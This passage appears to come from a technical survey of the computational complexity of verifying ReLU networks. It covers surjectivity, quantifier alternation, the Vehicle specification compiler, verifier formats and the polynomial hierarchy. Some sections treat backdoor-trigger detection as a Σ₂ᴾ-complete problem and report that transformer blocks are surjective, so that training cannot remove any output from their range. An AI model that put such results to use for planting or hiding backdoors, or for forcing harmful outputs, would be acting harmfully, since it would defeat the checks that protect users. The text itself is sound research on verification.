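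Non-interference has the same form, and so does the requirement that a small network always choose the same class as the large one it replaces. Counterfactual fairness has only one free input. In Wurm's version, a fixed linear rule computes the second input from the first by changing the protected attribute, for example from t to 1 − t, and the class has to stay the same.

These properties are hard to verify even though they are purely universal. Wurm shows that monotonicity, non-interference and counterfactual fairness are all co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, just like robustness. For monotonicity, he converts a logical formula into a network g(z) with values between 0 and 1. If the formula is unsatisfiable, g is 0 everywhere; otherwise, it reaches 1 somewhere. He then adds an input t in [0, 1] and sets the output to ReLU(g(z) − t). Wherever g(z) > 0, the output falls from g(z) to 0 as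 t rises from 0 to g(z). The new network is therefore monotone (non-decreasing) in t exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

Injectivity is just as hard to check. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that checking it is co-NP-complete even for a single layer of ReLU units. Such a layer is injective exactly when, in every region where the same units are active, the weights of those units suffice to recover all d inputs. The hidden layer of N fails this condition because only one unit is active where x + u is positive, and its output determines only the sum. Froese and colleagues also found an algorithm for one layer whose running time is about (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial, so checking a layer with few inputs is feasible even if it has many units.

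### Surjectivity, the textbook alternation

A network is surjective if it can produce every output:

∀y ∃x: N(x) = y.

None of the five tests removes the alternation. In general y does not determine x, both ranges are infinite, there is no premise, the equation ties x to y, and the two variables have different quantifiers. But for a network with one hidden layer and one output, Froese and colleagues show that the property is equivalent to a question with a single "there exists".

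The reason is that the output is one number and varies continuously with the input. If a continuous function on ℝᵈ takes two values, it also takes every value in between, so it reaches all real numbers exactly when it is unbounded both above and below. Boundedness does not depend on the biases in the hidden layer, because ReLU(z + b) and ReLU(z) never differ by more than |b|, and deleting the biases shifts the output by at most a constant. Let N₀ be the network without biases. Multiplying its input by a positive number λ multiplies its output by λ, so one positive value is enough to make it unbounded above, and one negative value makes it unbounded below. Hence

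∀y ∃x: N(x) = y is equivalent to (∃x: N₀(x) > 0) and (∃x: N₀(x) < 0).

That is two queries, but a result by Froese and colleagues makes one of them unnecessary. They give a polynomial-time method that either finds a point where N₀ is nonzero or establishes that there is none. If N₀ is negative at that point, the remaining query is whether N₀ is positive anywhere. If N₀ is positive there, one first reverses the signs of the output weights, and then the same query applies.

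The running example has no biases and is never negative, so it is not surjective. Subtracting the second ReLU instead of adding it makes the output x + u, which takes both signs, so the network becomes surjective.

The argument about values in between also works for bounded ranges. For a network with one output, "every y in [a, b] is the output of some x in the box P" holds exactly when some input in P gives at most a and some input in P gives at least b. The running example reaches every error from 0 to 3, because (0, 0) gives 0 and (2, 1) gives 3. However, the set of inputs must be connected. The function f(x) = x, restricted to [−2, −1] ∪ [1, 2], takes the values −2 and 2 but never 0.

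Whether the output is ever positive is NP-complete. Froese and colleagues prove the hardness by a reduction from a problem about graphs whose edges carry positive or negative whole numbers as weights: can one split the vertices into two groups so that the weights of the edges between the groups have a positive sum? Their network has one input per vertex and computes

the sum, over all edges {i, j}, of wᵢⱼ · (ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ)).

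Each bracket is |xᵢ − xⱼ|, the running example's network applied to xᵢ and −xⱼ. If the inputs are 1 for one group of vertices and 0 for the rest, the output is the total weight of the edges between the two groups. For example, suppose a triangle has weights 2 for ab, −1 for bc and −3 for ac. Separating b from a and c gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the output is positive when b's input is 1 and the others are 0. Inputs other than 0 and 1 can make the output positive only if some split has a positive weight. This is because any threshold splits the vertices into those with inputs above it and those with inputs below it, and the output is the sum of the weights of these splits, each multiplied by the length of the interval of thresholds that produces it.

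So this ∀∃ property is in NP at the level of a single query. Although its formula begins with "for all", one well-chosen input proves the property, so a "satisfiable" answer establishes that it holds.

### More outputs and more layers

The argument fails with two outputs. A network that maps (x, u) to (x + u, x + u) reaches every real number in each output separately, but it never produces the pair (0, 1). Froese and colleagues did not settle whether surjectivity with two or more outputs is in NP. They suspect that it may be complete for Π₂ᴾ, the class for ∀∃ properties at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Wurm's lemma shows that it is in Π₂ᴾ.

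For some architectures the answer is known for any number of outputs, and no query is needed. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, study the blocks from which transformers, the networks behind current language models, are built up. Such a block computes

g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x,

where f is a continuous function and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector so that its length stays below a fixed bound. Since LN(x) is bounded, so is f(LN(x)), say by M. Now take any target y and consider the function F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). It maps the ball of radius M + ‖y‖ + 1 into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function that does this leaves some point x* of the ball where it is. Then x* = y − f(LN(x*)), which rearranges to g(x*) = y. The block is surjective whatever its trained weights are, and so is any stack of such blocks.

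Layer normalisation involves division, so it cannot be expressed in linear real arithmetic, but the proof only requires it to be continuous and bounded. The proof therefore also applies to a ReLU network that clips each input to [−1, 1], passes the result through any further ReLU layers, and adds the original input at the end. By contrast, Jiang and Haghtalab show that the surjectivity of ordinary two-layer ReLU networks depends on the weights, and that it fails for a set of weights with positive volume.

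They conclude that training cannot remove a harmful output from the range of such a model. For a particular output y, "no input produces y" is a purely universal property, and surjectivity makes it false for every y. However, the theorem concerns arbitrary input vectors, whereas users of a language model can only enter text, which reaches a limited set of vectors. To illustrate the theorem, they found input vectors for which GPT-2, a 2019 language model, outputs a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article. The theorem does not imply that a text prompt exists that would produce this sentence, or that an attacker could always find the right vectors efficiently.

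The time needed to decide surjectivity also depends on the number of inputs. For a network with one output, d inputs and ℓ layers, counting the output layer, one can list all the regions on which the network is linear and check each. With at most n units per layer, this takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps times a polynomial. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a fixed number of layers, the exponent has to grow in proportion to d. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time. The result holds even with one hidden layer, so surjectivity lacks the kind of algorithm that makes injectivity of a single layer manageable for small d.

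For a network with a single input and any number of layers, surjectivity can be decided in polynomial time. The test deletes the biases, runs the network on 1 and −1, and checks that one result is positive and the other negative. But Froese and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to decide whether the original network, with its biases, is positive for some input. So unless P = NP, the property with two quantifiers is easier to decide here than the one with a single quantifier. With two inputs and unlimited depth, surjectivity becomes NP-hard as well.

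The form of a formula gives an upper bound on its difficulty but not a lower bound. If one of the five rewritings removes an alternation with little overhead, the alternation was only apparent. If none does, the alternation may still be harmless because of the network or the property. None of the five works on the running example, yet two queries decide it because |x + u| is convex. Showing that an alternation is real requires a proof of hardness for a whole family of networks and properties. A tool that accepts or rejects specifications by their quantifiers alone will therefore reject some that it could have decided.

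## How tools turn a property into existential queries, and where they refuse

Writing verifier queries by hand is slow and error-prone. A query about an image network needs constraints for every pixel, and its author has to get the negation, case splits and any unit conversions right. Vehicle is a specification language with a compiler that automates this. Users write a property with "forall", "exists", "and", "or" and "not", and the compiler turns it into existential queries. A verifier answers the queries, and Vehicle computes from the answers whether the property holds. Daggitt and colleagues describe the algorithm in their paper on compiling specifications, revised in February 2026.

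The algorithm translates the formula without looking at the network's weights. It treats N only as the name of a function with two inputs and one output, so the queries must correctly determine whether the property holds, whichever such function N is.

### From a formula to a tree of queries

The compiler works from the outside of the formula inwards. When it reaches a "not", it pushes the "not" inwards, swapping "and" with "or" and "forall" with "exists", until the "not" applies to a single comparison, which the compiler replaces with its opposite. For example, "not (x ≥ 7 and y < 3)" becomes "x < 7 or y ≥ 3". This step is necessary because the VNN-LIB 2.0 format has no "not". The format has all six comparisons (<, ≤, >, ≥, = and ≠), so every negated comparison has an equivalent.

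The compiler turns an "and" or an "or" outside every quantifier into a branching point in a tree and treats the two sides separately. An "exists" becomes a leaf, which holds a list of queries and is true if at least one of them is satisfiable. For a "forall", the compiler negates what follows, treats the result as an "exists" and marks the leaf as negated. A negated leaf is true if none of its queries is satisfiable.

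Take again the claim that 3 is the largest error in the running example:

(∃x ∃u: N(x, u) = 3) and (∀x ∀u: N(x, u) ≤ 3).

The tree has an "and" at the top. The left leaf holds the query for a pair with error 3, which is satisfiable, so this leaf is true. The right leaf negates the query for a pair with an error above 3. That query is unsatisfiable, so the right leaf is also true, and so is the whole claim. Daggitt and colleagues call such a tree equisatisfiable with the property, meaning that combining the query answers with the tree's "and", "or" and "not" operators always gives the property's truth value.

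### Solving for the user's variables

Inside a leaf, the compiler replaces each application of a network with fresh variables. For N(x, u) > 3, it introduces x₀ and x₁ for the network's inputs and y for its output. It then writes y > 3 and records the equations x₀ = x and x₁ = u. If one network's output is another's input, the recorded equation contains a network, and the compiler treats that equation the same way.

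The compiler must then eliminate the user's own variables, because a VNN-LIB query can only refer to the inputs, outputs and hidden values of networks. (SMT-LIB, the corresponding format for general-purpose solvers, allows any number of extra variables.) In the running example, this only requires replacing x and u with x₀ and x₁. In other cases, the compiler has to solve equations. In one of the paper's examples, a network receives a₀ + a₁ and a₀ − a₁ as its inputs, and the user requires a₀ and a₁ to be positive. The compiler finds that a₀ = (x₀ + x₁)/2 and a₁ = (x₀ − x₁)/2, and the query requires both expressions to be positive.

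Changes of units make this step useful in practice. In 2025, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, worked through the case of a car in a cross-wind on a straight road 6 metres wide. A neural network receives the current and the previous sensor reading of the car's position and changes its sideways velocity. The property is that if both readings are within 3.25 metres of the middle of the road, then the output, plus twice the current reading, minus the previous one, lies between −1.25 and 1.25. The network, however, expects readings that have shrunk from the range [−4, 4] to [0, 1]. A reading of p metres reaches it as x = (p + 4)/8, so p = 8x − 4. With this substitution, the condition on each reading becomes 0.09375 ≤ x ≤ 0.90625, and the two ways of violating the property become

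16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75 and 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≥ 5.25.

The compiler writes one query for each, and the property holds if both are unsatisfiable. A reader could not tell from the numbers in these queries that they describe a road, which is a good reason to have a program produce them.

An earlier paper on the same car, *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022), used a network with over 20,000 nodes and no rescaling. The verifier Marabou proved both queries in about 20 seconds on a laptop. From this result, the team proved in Agda, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, that the car never leaves the road. The proof assumes that the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step and that the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. This controller's safety property has no "there exists" in it because the trained network already supplies the steering, so nobody has to prove that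 a good steering action exists.

The equations do not always determine the user's variables. Suppose the network in the running example took the sum of drift and correction as its only input, so that M(s) = ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s) and the error is M(x + u). Then there is only one equation, s = x + u, for two variables. The compiler can replace u by s − x, but no equation is left for x, and the algorithm as printed stops with an error. Vehicle can get further by Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes variables from linear inequalities and which the 2025 paper lists among its techniques. The remaining constraints on x are −2 ≤ x ≤ 2 and s − 1 ≤ x ≤ s + 1. Some x meets them exactly when −3 ≤ s ≤ 3, so the query can require that and leave out x. The compiler can remove this "there exists" without the verifier's help because, after the substitution, x is no longer in the network's input and occurs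 only in linear inequalities.

### The size of the result

A condition such as 1 ≤ N(x, u) ≤ 3 stands for two inequalities that each contain the network N, so a naive translation would give the verifier two copies of it. Each extra copy can multiply the solving time, so the compiler merges copies whose inputs must be equal. For example, if f(u) and f(v) both occur and a clause elsewhere in the formula requires u = v, the compiler needs only one copy of f.

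The number of queries can grow quickly even without alternation. If two conditions joined by "and" each produce a list of queries, the compiler pairs every item on one list with every item on the other, so ten conditions with two alternatives each can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 queries. The compiler merges queries that solve for the user's variables in the same way, which VNN-LIB allows because a query may contain "or". Daggitt and colleagues exclude the remaining growth from their analysis of compilation time, reasoning that answering so many queries would take far longer than writing them.

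In their test, the compiler turned all ten properties of ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, into 42 queries in 0.470 seconds on average. For robustness and monotonicity, they varied the number of network inputs from 100 to 6,000, and compilation time grew in proportion. This depended on solving for whole images or vectors at once. When they made the compiler solve for each number separately, it became impractically slow on robustness properties of even fairly small networks. These times cover only writing the queries, and answering them can take hours or days for a large network. None of the three specifications alternates between "for all" and "there exists".

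### The line that refuses

Once the compiler is inside an "exists", it switches to a second procedure for the body of the quantifier. This procedure deals with a further "exists" just as it dealt with the first. For a "forall" it has only this line:

`case forall (v : τ). e → throw AlternatingQuantifiersError`

Here v is the variable, τ is its type and e is the rest of the formula. The safety property in the running example, ∀x ∃u: N(x, u) ≤ 1, reaches this line because its negation is ∃x ∀u: N(x, u) > 1. The compiler starts on the body of ∃x, finds ∀u and stops. The property with the quantifiers in the other order, "one correction works for every drift", reaches the same line without negation.

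The compiler handles an outer "forall" by negating it and marking a leaf. This works because the query returns a single yes or no, which a "not" can reverse. The same method fails for a "forall" inside ∃x, because the truth of "∀u: N(x, u) > 1" depends on x. It is true for drifts beyond 2 in either direction and false for all others. To continue, the compiler would need this whole set of drifts, but a query returns only a yes or no. The tree can combine finished answers, but it cannot pass a value of x from one query to another.

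Daggitt and colleagues describe the ban on alternation as an unavoidable consequence of what current solvers can do. As printed, however, the line rejects more than it has to. The claim about the largest error can also take this form:

∃x ∃u: (N(x, u) = 3 and ∀x′ ∀u′: N(x′, u′) ≤ 3).

The compiler rejects this version because the "forall" is now inside the "exists", even though x′ and u′ are unrelated to x and u. Its procedure does not check whether the inner formula uses the outer variables. Moving one bracket gives the earlier version, which the compiler accepts.

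It is also too strict about a "there exists" that merely names an output:

∀x ∀u ∃y: (y = N(x, u) and y ≤ 3).

After the negation, the quantifier on y is a "forall" inside an "exists", and the compiler stops with an error. The user has to write N(x, u) ≤ 3 instead. These errors force some rewriting but do no other harm, since the compiler never gives a wrong answer instead of an error. But a user who keeps changing a specification until it compiles may end up with a different property from the one they intended.

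### Why the obvious repairs fail

The two queries about a single pair (x, u) gave the same answers for the narrow range of drifts as for the wide one. The following table shows that other verifier queries that might seem suitable also fail to distinguish the two ranges.

| Question | x in [−2, 2] | x in [−2.5, 2.5] |
|---|---|---|
| Does every drift have a correction that keeps the error at 1 or less? (the property) | yes | no |
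| Does some pair (x, u) have an error of at most 1? | yes | yes |
| Does some pair have an error above 1? | yes | yes |
| Do all pairs have an error of at most 1? | no | no |
| Does the correction u = 0 work for every drift? | no | no |
| Do the drifts −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 each have a correction that works? | yes | yes |

The two columns are identical below the first row, so any rule for combining these answers gives the same verdict for both ranges, and that verdict is wrong for one of them.

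None of these repairs works. The query for a safe pair finds one drift that has a good correction, but the property requires a good correction for every drift. The query for an unsafe pair finds a bad correction, which doesn't matter if the same drift also has a good one. Requiring every correction to work, or fixing u = 0 in advance, makes the property stronger, so proving it would prove the original, but disproving it would leave the original undecided. Sampling drifts makes the property weaker. On the wider range, the drifts that have no good correction all lie above 2 or below −2, where the sample has no points. A finer grid would detect these drifts but could miss others confined to a narrower range.

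Another idea is to try only the strongest corrections, u = −1 and u = 1. A drift defeats both if N(x, −1) > 1 and N(x, 1) > 1, and one query over two copies of the network can search for such a drift. This gives the right answer on both ranges of the running example, where only drifts beyond 2 in either direction defeat both corrections, but it can fail with other numbers. Suppose the error has to be at most 0.5 and the drift stays within [−1.5, 1.5]. Every drift then has a good correction, since the smallest possible error is |x| − 1 when |x| > 1 and 0 otherwise. But a small drift needs a small correction, and at x = 0 both extreme corrections produce an error of 1. The query is therefore satisfiable, and the property looks false even though it holds.

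Two queries at the ends of the range settle the running example, but choosing them requires knowing that N is convex. A compiler that treats the network as an unknown function has no basis for choosing them.

### How Vehicle's refusals changed

The 2022 version of Vehicle had a cruder test. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the compiler checked which quantifiers a property contained. It left a property with only "exists" as it was, negated a property with only "forall", and reported an error if it found both. An old version of the *Quantifiers* page in Vehicle's user manual gives the same rule for variables with infinite ranges, with surjectivity as its example of a forbidden property. Hiding the inner quantifier in a helper function makes no difference, because the compiler expands the function. Both quantifiers may appear in one file if they belong to different properties. A user could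 therefore verify the two halves of "3 is the largest error" as separate properties, but not their conjunction.

By January 2023 the test had become finer. Daggitt, Atkey and colleagues (2023), in *Compiling Higher-Order Specifications to SMT Solvers*, sort formulas into five classes, according to whether they have

- no quantifiers,
- only "exists",
- only "forall",
- both kinds side by side, which they call parallel, or
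- one kind within the scope of the other, which they call alternating.

A type checker, the part of a compiler that normally catches mistakes such as adding a number to a word, works out a formula's class from its smallest parts upwards. Negating a formula that has only "exists" gives one that has only "forall", and vice versa. Joining a formula that has only "exists" to one that has only "forall" gives a parallel formula. Putting a "forall" in front of a formula that contains an "exists", or an "exists" in front of one that contains a "forall", makes it alternating. Quantifiers over a finite list of positions do not affect the class. Vehicle can translate every class except alternating formulas.

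The method finds alternations that the eye can miss. For instance,

∀y not (∀x: f(x) ≠ y)

contains only "forall", but the "not" turns the inner one into an "exists", and the formula is surjectivity again. The current manual page, Vehicle's *Verifying a specification*, gives this example to show that alternation is a matter of logic and not of spelling. That is true of alternation itself, but Vehicle's test still depends on how the author arranges the formula, as the following comparison shows. All variables have the ranges of the running example.

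| Property | Can rewriting avoid the alternation? | 2022 compiler | 2026 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∀x ∀u: N(x, u) ≤ 3 | it has none | accepts | accepts |
| (∃x ∃u: N(x, u) = 3) and (∀x ∀u: N(x, u) ≤ 3) | yes | refuses | accepts |
| ∃x ∃u: (N(x, u) = 3 and ∀x′ ∀u′: N(x′, u′) ≤ 3) | yes | refuses | refuses |
| ∀x ∀u ∃y: (y = N(x, u) and y ≤ 3) | yes | refuses | refuses |
| ∀x ∃u: N(x, u) ≤ 1 | no | refuses | refuses |

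The 2023 paper is mainly about how to explain a refusal. In a long specification, the two quantifiers may be hundreds of lines apart, with several helper functions between them. The type checker therefore records where each quantifier came from and what has happened to it since. For surjectivity, the error message gives the line and column of the inner "exists", the function that returned it, and the position of the outer "forall" it alternates with. If a "not" turned one quantifier into the other, the message includes that too.

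Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that the type checker rejects some formulas that a solver could handle, because it never simplifies them. For example, it treats "false and there is an x ≥ 0" as containing a quantifier, although the statement is plainly false. They suggest either a strict compiler, which rejects whatever fails the check and leaves the user to rewrite it, or a more lenient one, which first expands and simplifies the specification and runs the type checker only to explain a failure. The lenient compiler accepts every specification that the translation can handle, but its error messages are occasionally misleading.

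The paper's claim that no set of quantifier-free queries is equivalent to surjectivity is correct if the translation has to work for every function f. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output, a single query does decide surjectivity, but it concerns a modified network without its biases. To write that query, a compiler would have to open the network and change it, which Vehicle's compiler does not do.

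Vehicle has other uses for an alternating property that it rejects for verification. Its current *Quantifiers* page lists infinite quantifiers as fully supported for training networks and for export to four proof systems (Agda, Rocq, Imandra and Isabelle), but only partially supported for verification. In a proof assistant such as Agda, "for every drift there is a correction" is an ordinary statement, but somebody has to prove it, which is hard to do directly for a network of useful size. According to the 2025 paper by Daggitt and colleagues, the largest network verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons, while specialised verifiers had handled networks with millions.

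### Other formats and verifiers

Vehicle's limit comes from the tools below it. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new query format on 14 December 2025, and the paper by Roy and colleagues followed in May 2026. A query can now involve several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, as well as values in hidden layers, whereas the previous version allowed one network with one input and one output. Users can also declare that two networks are the same, so that a solver can reuse what it has worked out about one of them.

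All of this widens the range of the implicit "there exists" but adds no second quantifier. For a controller with three settings, a user can now declare the three copies of N directly. If u can be anywhere in [−1, 1], this would take infinitely many declarations. Roy and colleagues mention proposals for future versions, such as derivatives of networks and a common format for proof certificates, but neither would add a quantifier.

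The format also limits what VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for verifiers, can measure. Roy and colleagues expected the 2026 round to include benchmarks in the new version of the format. In either version, an instance is a single existential query, so a benchmark could include one step of an alternating problem, such as the search for a correction at one fixed drift, but not the whole alternating property. A good result in the competition is therefore no evidence that a verifier can handle such properties.

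Marabou, which Vehicle calls by default, has a still simpler input language. A query is a list of linear equations and inequalities that must all hold at once, written over the network's inputs (x0, x1, ...) and outputs (y0, y1, ...). The language has no "or", so Vehicle has to split alternatives into separate queries, as it did for the car. Daggitt and colleagues chose Marabou in 2022 because it could handle inequalities that mix inputs with outputs, which verifiers that work by computing bounds on the output could not do at the time. The 2026 paper lists Marabou and β-CROWN, one of the methods behind the leading verifier α,β-CROWN, as examples of solvers, and states that solvers support only satisfiability queries.

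DNNV, a Python framework, and CAISAR, which builds on the program verification language WhyML, also let users write specifications at a higher level. According to Daggitt and colleagues, who make a competing tool, each either provides templates for fixed kinds of property or restricts its language to what verifiers can take directly. They say that users cannot place quantifiers freely, and that a specification can apply only one network, and only once. If this is right, users cannot write the running example's property in either language, so neither tool needs an error message for it. The DNNV and CAISAR teams might describe their tools differently.

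Making specifications easier to write does not remove the limit either. *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) starts from English sentences such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded". A language model picks out the object and the operation, an image detector finds the beak, and a program writes a robustness query for that part of the picture. In tests on bird photographs and credit data, the language models identified the objects and operations correctly in 85 to 100 per cent of cases. The detector was less reliable at finding the right part of a bird. Its best single setting succeeded in 55 per cent of cases, and at least one setting succeeded in 83 per cent. Every query has the form "if the input meets this condition, the output meets that one", and the verifier looks for a counterexample. "For every drift there is a correction" does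 not fit this form, however accurately the language model interprets the sentence.

### Solvers that accept nested quantifiers

General-purpose solvers for logical formulas, such as the widely used Z3 and cvc5, do not have this restriction and accept formulas that nest "for all" and "there exists". A user could give Z3 the running example's property as it stands. Because linear real arithmetic is decidable, the answer can in principle always be computed.

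A solver that accepts a formula may still fail to decide it. Daggitt and colleagues (2023) give a small example in F*, a programming language that uses Z3 to check claims about programs. They gave F* the function f(x) = x + 1 on the integers and the claim that for every y there is an x with f(x) = y. The claim is true, since x = y − 1 always works, but Z3 returned "unknown" with the reason "incomplete quantifiers". F*'s output suggested allowing more resources, which would not have helped, and did not mention that the quantifiers alternate. Z3 might still decide the bare arithmetic formula, because F* translates programs into a richer logic before calling the solver. In that logic, Z3 often relies on heuristics to choose which values to try for a quantified variable, and F* lets programmers add hints to guide the choice.

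The example involves no neural network, so it is a poor guide to how Z3 would handle a trained one, whose size is likely to cause difficulty. Daggitt and colleagues explain that networks are so large and complex that they need specialised solvers, which generally support only part of quantifier-free linear arithmetic. Anyone verifying an alternating property therefore has to choose between a language that can express it and solvers built for networks of realistic size. Even Z3 rejects surjectivity if the user declares that the problem belongs to quantifier-free linear arithmetic. It reports that it does not support the quantifiers, but does not show where they are or how they interact.

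## Why polynomially many existential queries cannot decide these properties in general

The queries that failed on the running example do not show that a cleverer choice would fail too, and two well-chosen queries do settle that example. Ruling out every choice at once takes a comparison between whole classes of problems:

1. A single existential query about a ReLU network is in the class NP.
2. A property with two blocks of quantifiers is in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.
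3. Some of these properties are as hard as any problem on that level.
4. If polynomially many queries decided one of them, the hierarchy would collapse.

### One query is in NP

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how the work of solving them grows with n, the number of symbols needed to write the problem down. For a verification problem, n is the combined length of the network and the property. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps never exceeds a fixed power of n. For example, deciding whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution is in P.

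NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a string of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The best-known example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. That assignment is the certificate. The class co-NP contains the problems in which every "no" has such a certificate. Local robustness is one of them, because a nearby input that changes the network's decision proves that the network is not robust.

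For an existential query, the natural certificate is an input that meets the constraints. But an input is a list of real numbers, which might have infinitely many digits. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) retells a 2021 proof that instead uses an activation pattern as the certificate. The pattern has one bit per ReLU unit, which records whether the unit passes on its weighted sum or outputs 0. Under a given pattern the network is linear, so the checker adds one inequality per unit to make the input agree with the pattern, then solves the resulting linear program in polynomial time.

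In the query for a pair (x, u) with an error above 1, the pattern "first unit on, second unit off" reduces N(x, u) to x + u. The constraints are then −2 ≤ x ≤ 2, −1 ≤ u ≤ 1, x + u ≥ 0 and x + u > 1, and (2, 1) satisfies them. If a linear program has a solution, it has one with polynomially many digits, so that input can serve as a certificate.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class has a polynomial-time reduction to it, meaning a translation that preserves the answer. It is complete for the class if it also belongs to that class. Existential queries are NP-complete. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) shows that they remain so even when the only question is whether one given input has an adversarial example nearby. The rest of the argument needs only the fact that these queries are in NP, which is the easier half of NP-completeness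 to prove.

### Two blocks of quantifiers and the second level

Some problems seem to have no short certificate for either answer. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, start from the question whether the largest independent set in a graph has exactly k vertices. (An independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them.) A set of k vertices does not prove a "yes", because a larger one may exist. To cover such problems, they allow two quantifiers. A problem is in Σ₂ᴾ if, for every instance I,

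the answer to I is "yes" exactly when ∃p ∀q: C(I, p, q) succeeds,

where p and q are strings of 0s and 1s of polynomial length and C is a check that runs in polynomial time. Π₂ᴾ has ∀p ∃q instead. Negating a Σ₂ᴾ problem gives a Π₂ᴾ problem, and each of the two classes contains both NP and co-NP, since the check may ignore one of the strings. Three alternating quantifiers define the third level, and so on. The polynomial hierarchy is the union of all levels.

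Placing a problem in a complexity class gives only an upper bound on its difficulty. Two NP questions (is there an independent set of k vertices, and is there one of k + 1?) settle whether a graph's largest independent set has exactly k vertices, just as two queries settled the claim that 3 is the largest error in the running example.

The quantifiers in a network property range over real numbers rather than strings, but a finite set of numbers is enough to decide the property. In *A Decision Procedure for the First Order Theory of Real Addition*, Ferrante and Rackoff (1975) showed that a sentence of linear real arithmetic keeps its truth value if each quantifier ranges only over a suitable finite set of fractions. For the running example, multiples of ½ are enough. Every drift from −2 to 2 that is a multiple of ½ has a correction among −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1, but the drift 2.5 has none. Whole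 numbers would not be enough, because they miss 2.5. Restricting the quantifiers to a finite set is not a shortcut in general, because the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Sontag (1985) showed in *Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy* that deciding sentences with k alternating blocks of quantifiers is complete for level k of the hierarchy (Σₖᴾ if the first quantifier is "there exists", Πₖᴾ if it is "for all"). Cucker and Koiran (1994) similarly found in *Computing over the reals with addition and order* that quantifying over real numbers is equivalent to quantifying over {0, 1} in a linear model of computation, where machines can add and compare real numbers but cannot multiply them together.

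Wurm applies Sontag's theorem to networks. A network's formula is short and its hidden values add no quantifier blocks, so a property with k blocks of quantifiers over inputs is in Σₖᴾ or Πₖᴾ. The running example's property is in Π₂ᴾ. The activation-pattern proof covers the case k = 1, which verification researchers had proved repeatedly for separate problems.

Surjectivity of a network with one hidden layer and one output has the prefix ∀∃ but is in NP, so Wurm's introduction goes too far when it places each property at the level given by its prefix "and nowhere else". Sontag's theorem includes a hardness result, but that result is about arbitrary formulas, while a verification problem combines a network with a fairly simple condition. Showing that some natural property of networks is as hard as the second level allows would therefore need a separate proof.

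### Backdoor triggers: a complete problem

Wurm gives such a proof for backdoor triggers. The property holds if some patch, with pixel values from a finite list G, makes the network output class j on every input that carries the patch. The problem is in Σ₂ᴾ because the patch is a short string and checking a given patch is in co-NP.

Wurm proves hardness starting from a logic problem known to be Σ₂ᴾ-complete. An instance is a list of m clauses, each of which joins three literals (variables or their negations) with "or". The variables are split into two groups, u and v. The problem is to decide whether there is an assignment to the u variables for which no assignment to the v variables satisfies all m clauses.

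The reduction turns the clauses into a ReLU network with one input z per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For each variable, the network computes the values of its two literals:

value of the variable = 2·ReLU(z − ½) − 2·ReLU(z − 1),

value of its negation = 2·ReLU(½ − z) − 2·ReLU(−z).

At z = 1 these are 1 and 0, and at z = 0 they are 0 and 1. For each clause, the network sums the three literal values to get s and computes ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), which caps the sum at 1. The first output, M, is the total of these capped sums over all clauses. If every input is 0 or 1, M is the number of satisfied clauses. On any other input, M is at most the number of clauses that the input would satisfy after rounding each coordinate to 0 or 1, so an attacker cannot reach a higher count with fractional inputs.

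The second output, for the target class j, is the constant m − ½. The network therefore chooses j exactly when M is below m − ½, which for 0/1 inputs means that at least one clause fails. The patch consists of the u coordinates, and G is {0, 1}. A patch is a trigger exactly when, with u set to its values, no assignment to the other variables satisfies all the clauses.

For example, suppose the clauses are (¬u ∨ ¬v) and (¬u ∨ v), with the last literal of each repeated so that each clause has three literals. The threshold is then 2 − ½ = 1.5.

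With the patch u = 1, the literal ¬u is false, so the first clause depends on ¬v and the second on v. When v is 0 or 1, exactly one clause is true, so the count is 1. When v is in between, at most one of the two literals is above 0, so M cannot exceed 1. The target class therefore wins on every input, so u = 1 is a trigger. With the patch u = 0, both clauses are true whatever v is, so M is 2 and the target class never wins.

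The network has four units per variable, two per clause and two outputs, for a total of 14 in this example. Since its size grows only in proportion to the formula's size, any fast method for finding triggers would also give a fast method for every problem in Σ₂ᴾ.

Other network problems are also Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Bassan and colleagues prove this for finding a smallest set of features that, when held fixed, keeps a ReLU network's decision the same for every change to the other features within a given distance, including when the features are continuous. Even finding a set whose size is within a factor slightly below √n of the smallest, where n is the number of features, is Σ₂ᴾ-hard. Replacing the inner "for all" with a single fixed baseline value for the other features makes the problem NP-complete, because one run of the network then checks a proposed set.

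Marro and Lombardi proved a result of this kind for training. Attacking a ReLU classifier near a given input is NP-complete, but finding weights that make the classifier robust near that input is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. In their proof, the weights that may vary are restricted to 0 and 1 and correspond to u, while the input corresponds to v. They suggest this asymmetry is one reason attackers have so often broken new defences.

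### From few queries to a collapse

The class Pᴺᴾ contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it can call an oracle, here a verifier, that answers NP questions. This covers the query trees that Vehicle produces, but the algorithm may also choose each query based on earlier answers and alter the network before querying the verifier, as the surjectivity test does by deleting biases.

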